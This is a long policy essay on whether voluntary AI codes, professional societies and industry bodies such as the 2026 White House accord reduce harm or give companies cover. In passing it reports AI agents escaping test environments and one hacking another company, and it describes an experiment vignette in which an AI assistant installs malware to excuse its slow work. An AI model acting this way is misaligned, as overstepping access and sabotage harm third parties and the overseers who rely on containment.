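# Professional societies, industry consortia and voluntary codes in the safe adoption of AI

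## Who sets voluntary rules for AI, and how their success can be judged

Much of the written guidance on using artificial intelligence safely comes from practitioner bodies, which are groups of people or firms in a field that set rules for their members but have no legal power of their own. They include colleges of radiologists, institutions of engineers, hospital coalitions and groups of AI companies. Most members face no legal penalty if they ignore the rules. Practitioner bodies are far older than AI, and much of the evidence on whether their rules work comes from chemical plants, paper mills and operating theatres.

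### The bodies and their rules

A professional society's members are individual practitioners. The American College of Radiology (2026) approved a practice parameter (a guidance document) for imaging AI at its annual meeting. An imaging facility that follows it sets up a governance group, keeps an inventory of its AI tools, tests them locally before deployment, monitors them for drift (a decline in performance over time) and sets rules for when to stop using a tool. Other societies write in more general terms. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), the main society for computing professionals, last revised its code of ethics in 2018, and the AI researchers' association AAAI adapted its own code from that one. Britain's society for civil engineers, ICE (2026), overhauled its code of conduct in April 2026, partly because of AI.

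A sector consortium is a practitioner body whose members are organisations. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for companies that build the most capable AI models. It identifies best practices, supports safety research and passes information between firms and governments, as its *Our mission* sets out. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

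A voluntary code is a written set of rules or promises that nobody has a legal duty to adopt. A prominent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It has four layers of control: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories of a newer code, the ten Dumfries House Principles, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft (LaCasse, 4 December 2026, *UK secures latest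 AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a written standard. The Joint Commission, which accredits US healthcare organisations, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026, Healthcare Dive reported. It had announced the plan a year earlier with the Coalition for Health AI, a consortium founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). In July, the New Jersey hospital network Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) became the first to earn the certification. The Joint Commission assesses how an organisation governs its AI but does not evaluate individual AI products (according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman), so a certified hospital could still be using a poor model.

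A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers. According to the Cato Institute, industry participants develop the rules, inspect firms and can expel members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. AI has no such body yet, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering one in early September 2026.

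### How far the state is involved

The term "self-regulation" covers arrangements that differ widely in who can punish a breach. Some rules have no state role. If a radiology department ignores its college's guidance on AI, no agency enforces that guidance against it. Other rules come from industry but operate under state supervision. FINRA, for example, can expel brokers with the backing of a public agency. Still others begin as voluntary commitments that a legislature or agency later makes binding, even on firms that never signed them.

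The White House accord is hard to classify because a president hosted the signing, yet no agency supervises the signatories. The text allows for later codification but commits no one to it. The accord fits better into an OECD typology that Harrison uses in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*. The typology distinguishes agreements that government and industry negotiate, often under a threat of regulation; public programmes that any firm may join; and unilateral programmes that industry or another non-state body runs. The accord looks most like a negotiated agreement, though the threat of regulation was faint because Trump had been resisting calls for new AI safety rules.

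Harrison warns that lessons from legally binding Dutch environmental covenants may not carry over to non-binding gentlemen's agreements. By the same reasoning, a good record for FINRA would be weak grounds for trusting a pledge that no one supervises.

### A ladder of evidence

The claim that a code "works" can mean at least four things, and each is harder to establish than the one before it.

1. **Adoption:** an organisation signs the code, or a society publishes it.
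2. **Compliance:** members do what the text requires, such as forming a committee or filing a report.
3. **Practice:** people do their daily work differently.
4. **Harm:** fewer people get hurt.

A hypothetical hospital runs twelve AI tools. In January its chief executive signs a code that commits signatories to forming an AI committee and testing tools on local data. By March the committee is meeting monthly. It tests one tool, which flags bleeding on head scans, against 500 of the hospital's own past scans, and the tool does well. Nobody tests the other eleven, including one that drafts discharge letters and sometimes gets drug doses wrong. The hospital records 40 harmful errors involving AI in the year before the code and 41 in the year after.

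A survey of signatories would count this hospital as a success. So would a questionnaire on whether it has a committee and does local testing, because the honest answer to both is yes. A visitor to the radiology department might even find changed practice, since the radiologists there now know how often their tool misses a bleed. Only someone who had counted errors in both years would discover that patients were no safer. (Even then the count needs care. If the hospital had doubled its use of AI in the meantime, 41 errors would be rather good news.)

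Inspections often check whether procedures exist rather than whether people follow them. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes two kinds of check on American chemical distributors. One confirmed that a distributor had a documented procedure for a task such as unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. The other recorded how workers actually unloaded the trucks. A group of chemical manufacturers found the first check insufficient and negotiated for the second. The Joint Commission's AI certification focuses on governance, policies and training, so it is mainly evidence that procedures are in place.

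Data on harm are often missing. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring at all. Without figures on harm, evaluators have tended to rely on softer effects, such as trust between business and government. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2011) consider changes in business culture worth measuring because they may lead indirectly to environmental improvement. Harrison thinks it premature to assume that they do, and adds that close cooperation can lead to industry capturing its regulator. Harrison's caution seems right for judging safety, where a better culture should count once it changes what people do.

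A fall in harm does not prove that a code worked either, because something else may have caused it. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by the end of 1992 and by half by the end of 1995. Companies joined by writing a letter that pledged some reduction. By 1995 releases had fallen 55 per cent from their 1988 level, and many people, including the agency, treated the programme as a model. But Harrison found that more than a quarter of the reduction came before the programme existed, and that firms that never joined made another large part of it. Between 1990 and 1995 participants did cut their releases by 19 percentage points more than non-participants, which amounted to 11 per cent of all releases in 1990. Harrison puts the programme's true effect below 11 per cent. That figure is probably too high because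 firms already under pressure were more likely to join, and because two of the chemicals, which an international ozone treaty covered anyway, accounted for 27 per cent of the reductions over those years.

The choice of baseline can reduce a result to a fifth of its claimed size. The easiest baseline is an earlier year. A better one is what would have happened without the code, and the hardest is what would have happened under a different policy, such as a law.

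### Filling a gap and giving cover

A voluntary code can affect lawmaking as well as harm. It fills a gap if it reduces harm where no legal rule applies and does not make a needed rule less likely. To show this, an observer would need evidence that no binding rule covered the conduct, and that harm fell further among members than among similar non-members, or further than expected from the earlier trend. The observer would also need evidence that lawmakers carried on much as before, with bills still moving and officials not treating the code as a reason to wait.

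A code gives cover if it reduces the pressure for stronger measures without reducing harm. Evidence of this would be no drop in harm on the same comparison, together with signs that the code had eased the pressure. A legislator might drop a bill and name the code as the reason, a regulator might postpone a rule, or insurers and customers might stop asking questions. A company that cites its code while lobbying shows only that it wants cover, not that the code has persuaded anyone.

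Motive plays no part in either test. A cynical code can still prevent accidents, and a sincere one can lull a legislature.

Some codes will pass neither test because they change nothing. A code is harder to judge when it reduces harm a little but also delays a law that would have reduced it more. Harrison notices a double standard in which critics measure regulation against perfect compliance and efficiency, while supporters of voluntary programmes welcome any improvement on the present. A fair comparison looks at how, in practice, firms follow the code and officials enforce the law. Whether a law is "needed" is also a matter of judgement, and someone who thinks no AI law is ever needed will never conclude that a code gives cover. A workable reading is that a rule is needed where serious harm continues despite the code.

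### Why industries write codes at all

Most trade associations, which are consortia of competitors in one industry, don't write codes for their members. In a 1999 survey, Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written codes of environmental management. Their reluctance is understandable, because an association depends on its members' fees, and a firm that dislikes a costly code can resign and still enjoy much of what the association's lobbying wins. Members who stay may be tempted to free ride, benefiting from the reputation the code earns without paying to follow it.

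The industries that wrote codes anyway had mostly lost the public's trust. American chemical makers adopted theirs in 1989, after the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and polls showed that many Americans thought the industry had no self-control. Oil companies followed in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill. Polls commissioned by forestry and paper companies found that about 55 per cent of respondents did not believe the companies practised sustainable forestry.

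Whether an industry adopts a voluntary code depends on its reputation as well as its danger. Nash contrasts the chemical industry with drug makers, which had no plans for a code even though a 1998 study put deaths from drug side effects in the United States above 100,000 a year. Patients feel the benefit of a medicine themselves, whereas few people knowingly buy bulk chemicals. The public therefore hears about the chemical industry mainly when something goes wrong, and one company's disaster damages the reputation of the others. A code is also more likely when a few very large firms dominate, because the industry's reputation rests mostly on them and they can afford to draft rules.

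The other motive came from customers. Textile makers wrote a code to set their goods apart from cheap imports. About a third of members took part, and they tended to supply brands such as Levi's that had their own codes. Chemical distributors wrote a code because the manufacturers who supplied them kept subjecting them to different audits.

Nash hypothesizes that such codes serve mainly to deflect regulation rather than to reduce environmental impact. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two-thirds of industry respondents said the most important benefit of voluntary agreements was the chance to avoid or postpone regulation, which lends the hypothesis some support.

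Nash's theory is based on only seven associations, but the frontier AI companies fit much of it. They are few and large, and the White House accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. They fit less well in that they sell directly to the public, as drug makers do, and millions of users see the benefits for themselves. The theory is also about firms, and professional societies can have more modest reasons for writing codes. The civil engineers' ethics committee, for example, took its members' own concerns into account when it revised their code.

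There are three positions on what voluntary rules achieve. One is that practitioners govern their field best, because they understand the work and can revise their rules faster than a legislature can. Another is that companies adopt voluntary codes to look responsible and to keep binding law away. The third is that voluntary rules can work, but only with outside enforcement, meaning that someone other than the code's author puts pressure on members to comply. That could be a court, an insurer, a customer, a regulator or whoever controls a technical system that members need.

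## The case for letting practitioners govern their own field

People who think practitioners govern their field best make four claims. Those who build and use AI learn of its failures first. They can revise a standard in months, whereas a statute takes years. Firms share a reputation, so one firm's accident harms all of them and each has a reason to police the others. And professionals take their work seriously enough to do it properly even when they couldn't be penalized for doing it badly.

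### Present defenders

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body for the most capable AI models. He argued that companies and countries are racing so hard that progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. Testing the models properly would take world-class specialists and a lot of computing power, and he expected industry to pay for most of it. The body would replace outdated tests often, "perhaps quarterly to start".

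Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that the other major lab leaders agreed at a high level. The idea also appealed to some opponents of regulation. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted a stronger body, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

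The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is generally suspicious of new rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomed the companies' September accord with the White House as "in many ways a positive step", but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. A month earlier, in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) had argued that new governance should address clear market failures or cases where regulatory uncertainty holds back important development. Cato's analysts don't welcome every voluntary scheme. In *Cato’s Londoño*, published in August, Londoño criticised the White House for not publishing a voluntary testing framework and for not asking what it was meant to achieve.

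The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2025) has a more practical worry, that hospitals are adopting AI now. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, presented the guidance it issued with the Joint Commission as a way of "keeping pace with the evolving field". The Joint Commission's president spoke of helping healthcare organisations "to self-govern with AI".

Academic defenders of self-governance usually attach conditions. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that voluntary joint testing and information sharing among labs could reduce catastrophic risks, but that US competition policy needs to permit it. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that competing private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection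 from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Congress should make membership of an industry body compulsory. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends the purest form of self-governance. As Winter and Bullock describe his view in *Radical Optionality*, government would enforce existing laws and otherwise help industry to regulate itself through non-binding "soft law".

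So most of these people, including Hassabis, want the state to have some role. Once his proposed body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Much of what follows is therefore about who should write the rules, and leaves open whether anyone should be free to ignore them.

### Who knows about failures first

Much of what a regulator would need to know about a model is a trade secret or exists only as know-how inside the company. Thomas gives training data, training techniques and safety test results as examples. Even with full access, an agency might struggle to hire people who could interpret this information, because government salaries and hiring rules are inflexible. Ball adds that only the developer can do some safety work, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities.

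Users can know things about a model that its developer doesn't. A developer can know exactly how it trained a model but not how often the model gets a dose wrong in one hospital's discharge letters, which the pharmacist there may find out within a week. This favours bodies like CHAI, whose members include both health systems and technology companies, over bodies made up only of developers.

But those who learn of a failure first may also have the most to lose by acting on it. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation that Hassabis took as his model, has faced this criticism for years. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. Kahn reports that a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits searched public records and found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA's former enforcement chief Brad Bennett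 has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply.

Thomas replies that industry can capture any regulator, and that technology companies already shape AI policy through opaque lobbying. A formal body would at least bring that influence into a public process. Its board could also include independent directors, who must form a majority on FINRA's board. Hassabis wants the standards body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that labs can't tune their models to pass them. These precautions are sensible, but they all bring in outsiders to check practitioners. Practitioners' knowledge is a good reason to have them draft the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide who has passed.

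### Months against years

Ball also writes that "We do not currently know how to govern AI" in *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system is safe or reliable, so the first rules will probably be wrong, and it matters a great deal how easy they are to change. Ball would have several private bodies try different approaches, and government could later write the successful ones into law.

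Rules for AI have already quickly become outdated. Several laws and proposals applied only to models above a fixed technical threshold. Developers then began producing "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Ball points out that many of the thresholds would not have covered these models, although they were among the most capable in existence.

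Industry bodies can move quickly. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then has 60 days to reverse them. A wholesale revision often takes a few months, according to Thomas. CHAI and the Joint Commission announced their partnership in June 2025 and published their first guidance that September. They saved some time by leaving the details open. The CHAI announcement describes the guidance as high-level recommendations for hospitals to interpret flexibly. But practitioner bodies are not always quick. The Association for Computing Machinery last updated its code of ethics in 2018.

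A body that can tighten a rule in months can loosen it as quickly. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because, it said, competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before release. Both examples come from Thomas and concern companies' own policies, but members who control a shared standard would face the same temptation. FINRA's 60-day window guards against this. It works because a government agency is watching, so FINRA's record does little to support letting an unsupervised body change its rules that fast.

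Another difficulty with learning by trial and error is that the errors have to be survivable. A hospital that finds its testing rule too lax can tighten it before the next purchase. But Thomas argues that some of the harms AI companies themselves warn about would be irreversible, and rules to prevent those have to be roughly right before an accident happens.

Ball thinks governments are slow for a good reason. They can seize property and imprison people, so citizens need predictable laws, and officials shouldn't rewrite them to experiment. Private bodies can experiment because they have no such powers. This is a strong argument for voluntary guidance, but it weakens as soon as a private body gains real power. If a company had to pass Hassabis's tests to sell a model in the United States, a quarterly change to the tests could shut it out of the market, so it could fairly expect the same predictability.

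### One firm's accident, everyone's problem

Rivals have a reason to police one another, because one company's failures can hurt the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a fishery that many boats share and a few can ruin. It cites a study in which one company's drug recall cut the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that outsiders had "painted" it "with the same brush".

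Barnett and King then tested the idea on American chemical companies. An accident at one firm did more damage to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up a self-regulatory institution. The damage to other firms may have fallen because plants became safer, or only because outsiders felt reassured.

The mechanism works only if outsiders can't or don't tell firms apart. If observers can judge one firm independently of its rivals, Barnett and King write, "no commons exists". A careful firm then has little to fear from a careless one, and may even gain its customers.

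Shared blame also gives a company less reason to be careful than it would have if it bore the blame alone. Suppose one of six AI companies can spend $150 million on safety to prevent an accident that would cost the industry $600 million in lost business. If customers blame only the company at fault, it stands to lose the full $600 million, so it pays for the precaution. If they blame all six equally, it stands to lose only $100 million and may prefer to take the risk. The other five would lose $500 million between them, so they have a strong reason to make it spend the money.

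The argument therefore works only if the other five can do something about it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that people sharing fisheries and forests could govern them without the state when they could negotiate rules, see who was following them and enforce them. AI companies can negotiate rules, but it is harder for them to see who is following them because they keep their training methods secret. Enforcing the rules may also be illegal, since Barnett and King note that competition law often forbids industry bodies to punish their members. For this reason, Felstead wants competition policy to adapt and Thomas wants a statute.

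In the meantime, competition discourages companies from limiting themselves. "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", writes Fauchet (2026) in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, and he thinks the same is true of countries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) likewise warned that a company that slows down alone simply loses ground. King, the co-author of the chemical study, responds to the point about countries in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. "Firms can regulate where nations cannot", he says, because they span the globe and often have more money than governments. But while a company can regulate its own foreign offices and suppliers, it can't regulate a foreign rival that has signed nothing and whose accident would still damage everyone's reputation. Hassabis would deal with holdouts by making the tests compulsory later. Kahn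 reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants a "clear and precise roadmap" for getting there, as well as independent audits.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments on whether people blame all of AI for one system's failure. In one, about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In some versions, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Readers of those versions thought worse of that kind of assistant in general, and the effect was about the same for chatbots and humans. In the other experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The bad AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs, but the bad human did not lower their opinion of humans in general.

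This gives some support to the shared-reputation argument, though it concerns opinions of AI systems, not of the companies that make them. Manoli and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed the firms that deployed service robots more than the robots themselves. Such blame could fall on one company without affecting its competitors.

Whether one AI company's failure hurts the others probably depends on who is judging them. A patient who hears that "an AI" missed a tumour is unlikely to know who built it, and may distrust the tool at the next hospital too. A bank choosing between two models can test both and read the incident reports. Legislators may treat all the firms in an industry alike even when they know the firms differ, because a single rule is easier to administer. Barnett and King give the example of a fee that the US government charged all chemical producers for cleaning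 up toxic waste, because it couldn't work out which of them had caused it. For frontier AI companies, a law that binds all of them may be the most plausible form of collective punishment. In that case, their motive for policing one another would come from the threat of legislation, and would weaken if legislation became less likely.

### Doing the job properly

Defenders of professional self-government think that a great deal of safety consists of acts that no inspector could observe. For example, a radiologist at the end of a long shift may look again at a scan that the software has passed as clear, even though nobody would know, or penalize them, if they didn't.

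AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* draws on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. One lesson is that a safety culture can come before safety regulation, and the example is the institute that American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. (Nuclear plants did already have a government regulator.)

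Firms, too, sometimes do more than the law requires. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers at electroplating and chemical plants. Most of the chemical firms that were concerned about their reputation had gone substantially beyond compliance, and fear of penalties mattered far less to large firms than to small and medium-sized ones. Frontier AI companies are large and care about their image, so they might behave similarly. But all these plants were subject to environmental law, and years of inspection and enforcement still influenced their managers, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without regulation.

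AI developers also lack much of what gives a doctor a professional identity. They need no licence to train a model, and their employers have more power over them than any professional society does. Even so, some of them act as members of a field as well as employees. In July 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, senior people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google signed a joint letter about the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They addressed their request to the US government, which suggests they didn't think their companies could set the pace alone.

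Others have resigned from frontier labs over safety. Thomas takes the resignations as a sign that competitive pressure is overwhelming the labs' safeguards. They also show that professional conscience is real, since people gave up very good jobs for it. But each resignation leaves the company with one fewer person willing to object, and the company may well release the model on schedule anyway.

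## The case that voluntary codes give companies cover

Medicine doesn't rely on doctors' consciences alone. A surgeon who operates drunk can lose the right to practise, and the patient can sue. Critics of voluntary AI codes often compare them with medicine, because many of the codes took their language from it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a count of at least 84 initiatives that had published AI principles, and a review which found that many had adopted principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that such principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development largely lacks.

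### What medicine has and AI development lacks

**Common aims and duties.** Doctors all work for the patient, even when they disagree, and law and professional codes turn this into a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put someone else's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, and the people a system affects, such as a defendant whom a court's software rates as high-risk, are often not its customers. Mittelstadt thinks this turns ethical decisions into a contest between interests.

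Congress has not since created such a duty for AI developers. Professionals who use AI, by contrast, keep their existing duties. A radiologist owes the patient the same care with or without software, and the American Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 that their ordinary duties of competence and confidentiality apply when they use generative AI. But these duties don't extend to the company that developed the AI. That company has no fiduciary relationship with the radiologist's patient, and the radiologist can't see how it trained the model.

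The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and was thoroughly paternalistic. Scandals later led to better rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In 2019 Mittelstadt found no comparable turning points in AI. He added that developers may never learn whom their systems have harmed, and that distance from victims tends to make professionals behave worse.

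AI may be at its turning point now. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked into another company during a security test, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). Two months later, companies signing the White House accord promised to empower staff to stop models from hacking. That promise draws on a failure, but it is still very general. The Nuremberg Code required researchers to get each subject's voluntary consent, whereas a promise of "robust internal controls" doesn't specify what an engineer should do. The radiologists' guidance of 2026 is much more specific, with its inventory of tools and its local tests. Perhaps an old profession can write usable AI rules because it already knows what work its members do.

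Words like "fair" and "dignity" have several reasonable meanings, and a code that uses them leaves the developer to choose. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants software to sort job applications. The company must first define a good employee, perhaps as someone who sells the most or someone who is rarely late. If poorer employees live further from work and are therefore late more often, the punctuality definition counts against them. It also counts against people with an immigrant background if they are poorer on average, even when they are better at the job. A company could promise "fairness" and adopt either definition without obviously breaking its word.

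Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and a stock of past cases for settling such questions. Methods for building values into software existed in 2019, but according to Mittelstadt, researchers had mostly tried them in universities, without the pressure to ship a product. Progress since then has mainly been on technical questions, such as how to test a tool locally, and contested words are as hard to interpret as before. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, LaCasse reports, commit developers to "a human-centred approach", but two companies could agree to that and mean quite different things by it.

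A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and disciplined by a licensing board, but a member expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery can go on writing software. Mittelstadt cites research that found codes affected conduct only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

The biggest difference between 2019 and 2026 is the legal pressure on AI companies and users. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the July hack, which relies on a California computer-fraud law. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says it is unclear which laws apply. Professional users can face penalties sooner. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.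 All of this pressure comes from courts and statutes, which supports Mittelstadt's view that principles need law behind them.

Mittelstadt's comparison therefore still holds for the companies that build AI, but it is much weaker for radiologists and lawyers, who remain subject to their profession's duties and penalties when they use AI. Mittelstadt finds it odd that society licenses professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement. He proposes licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. He wants AI ethics to examine companies and their business models as well as individual developers.

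### Ethics washing

A code without these supports might change nothing. It gives a company cover only if it also takes pressure off the company. Mittelstadt thinks this happens. A developer gives up nothing by signing a vague code and can improve its reputation at once, and such declarations give policymakers "a reason not to pursue new regulation". Policymakers may not act on that reason, but some survey experiments do find that voluntary action lowers support for a law.

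Critics call this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, the technology-policy researcher Ben Wagner argued that companies offer ethics in place of law, and especially in place of human rights, which people can enforce in court. A company can also go "ethics shopping" among dozens of frameworks for one that suits it. Wagner sets conditions for taking voluntary ethics seriously. Outsiders should take part from early on, someone independent should oversee the result, and the company should explain its decisions and justify its choice of values. The company should also make clear that its commitments don't replace fundamental rights, and say what happens when those commitments conflict with the law.

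The White House accord does moderately well on Wagner's test of independent oversight because it calls for an outside auditor. But it does not name one, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, agrees that companies use the language of ethics to defend self-regulation. But Bietti's 2020 paper, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, also criticises those of the companies' critics who had begun to treat all talk of ethics as public relations, as though moral philosophy were just corporate advisory boards. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing" and thinks it repeats the companies' mistake of reducing ethics to a tool. People still need moral argument to decide whether to build a system at all, or whether a proposed law is good.

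Wagner worries mainly about the loss of enforceable rules, and Bietti about the loss of serious moral argument. Suppose a company publishes a code for facial recognition and also lobbies for a law with the same content. On Wagner's account it has done little wrong, because its code isn't displacing law. On Bietti's account, one could still object that the code covers only accuracy and doesn't address whether the company should sell the system to the police.

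### How a rule can leave the work unchanged

An older idea from sociology explains how codes can fail without the intent to mislead that "ethics washing" suggests. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. A hospital or company that has the expected committees looks legitimate, which helps it attract money and staff. But the structures may not suit the work, and following them closely could slow it down. So organisations keep the structures separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

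Managers do this by leaving goals vague, avoiding close inspection, and trusting professionals to get on with their work. They also count procedures instead of results, so a hospital tracks how many patients it treats more closely than how many it cures. Everyone involved may be sincere. The hypothetical hospital with a monthly AI committee and eleven untested tools is decoupled in this sense, and its committee members probably believe they are making patients safer.

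Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored concerns staff had raised about the security of its models months before the July hack. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had published a safety framework well before this. The episode is consistent with decoupling, but a single case can't show how often decoupling happens, and newspapers don't usually report launches where staff raised a problem and it was fixed.

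Meyer and Rowan's theory is a reason to be wary of the accord in particular, because board committees and internal reviews are the kind of structure a company can add without changing its launch schedule. An outside auditor could make it harder to decouple these structures from the company's work, but only by examining how engineers actually test models.

Decoupling isn't always permanent. The sociologist Tim Hallett (2010) studied an American elementary school where teachers had long mostly ignored official accountability rules. When a new principal began enforcing the rules, they started to govern classroom practice, which caused the teachers considerable distress. A policy that a company adopts for show can still be useful to someone who later arrives and takes it seriously.

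### The critics of 2026

Before the accord existed, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was dumbfounded by the voluntary measures that the White House and industry were preparing. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said in an August interview with the New York Times, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. "No, thanks!" He wanted mandatory reviews of any AI system that people could use to create a pandemic.

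On 27 September Gates told NBC that "No one thinks self-regulation is enough", Reuters reported. Two days later President Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he was seeing. In December Gates wrote to Congress with more detailed proposals. Companies would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and regulators would get power to enforce restrictions, according to Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*.

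Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global affairs and now an investor, told a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September that companies "marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years" was not going to happen. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the argument was largely about politics. Clegg saw an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI in the cancellation of data centres, and expected it to get worse unless everybody had to meet baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability. But Clegg didn't think these standards had to include testing before release, and called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers had added rules for generative AI to a bill that predated ChatGPT.

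Of the three critics, only Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration and now directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was responding to the accord itself. He said that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, which he argued drives them to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). This is the most useful of the three criticisms because it identifies something a voluntary code doesn't change. Companies that sign are still in the race, and strangers still bear much of the loss if a company's model does damage. Liability would move some of that loss back to the company.

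The critics agree more about what is wrong with voluntary codes than about how to fix it. Gates wants companies to submit evaluations before release, but Clegg isn't sure that testing must happen before release. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) look for a middle course between industry-led self-regulation and strict pre-market approval in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

The companies don't agree among themselves either. Gates endorsed proposals for restrictions from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and both Amodei and Brockman signed the accord. This makes it harder to argue that every signatory wants to avoid legislation, though a large company may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Mark Zuckerberg, who also signed, had reportedly resisted a proposed independent standards body. The signatories may therefore disagree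 about whether the accord should lead to further restrictions.

### First step or cover

Zuckerberg answered the critics outside the White House by saying "this is a start". The accord leaves room for later codification. The history of medicine supports this reply somewhat, since its narrow 1847 code grew into a detailed one. But that took more than a century, and in the United States the reform of research ethics also needed a statute, the National Research Act of 1974. Mittelstadt accepts that AI principles would be a success if they led to a framework with clear duties to users.

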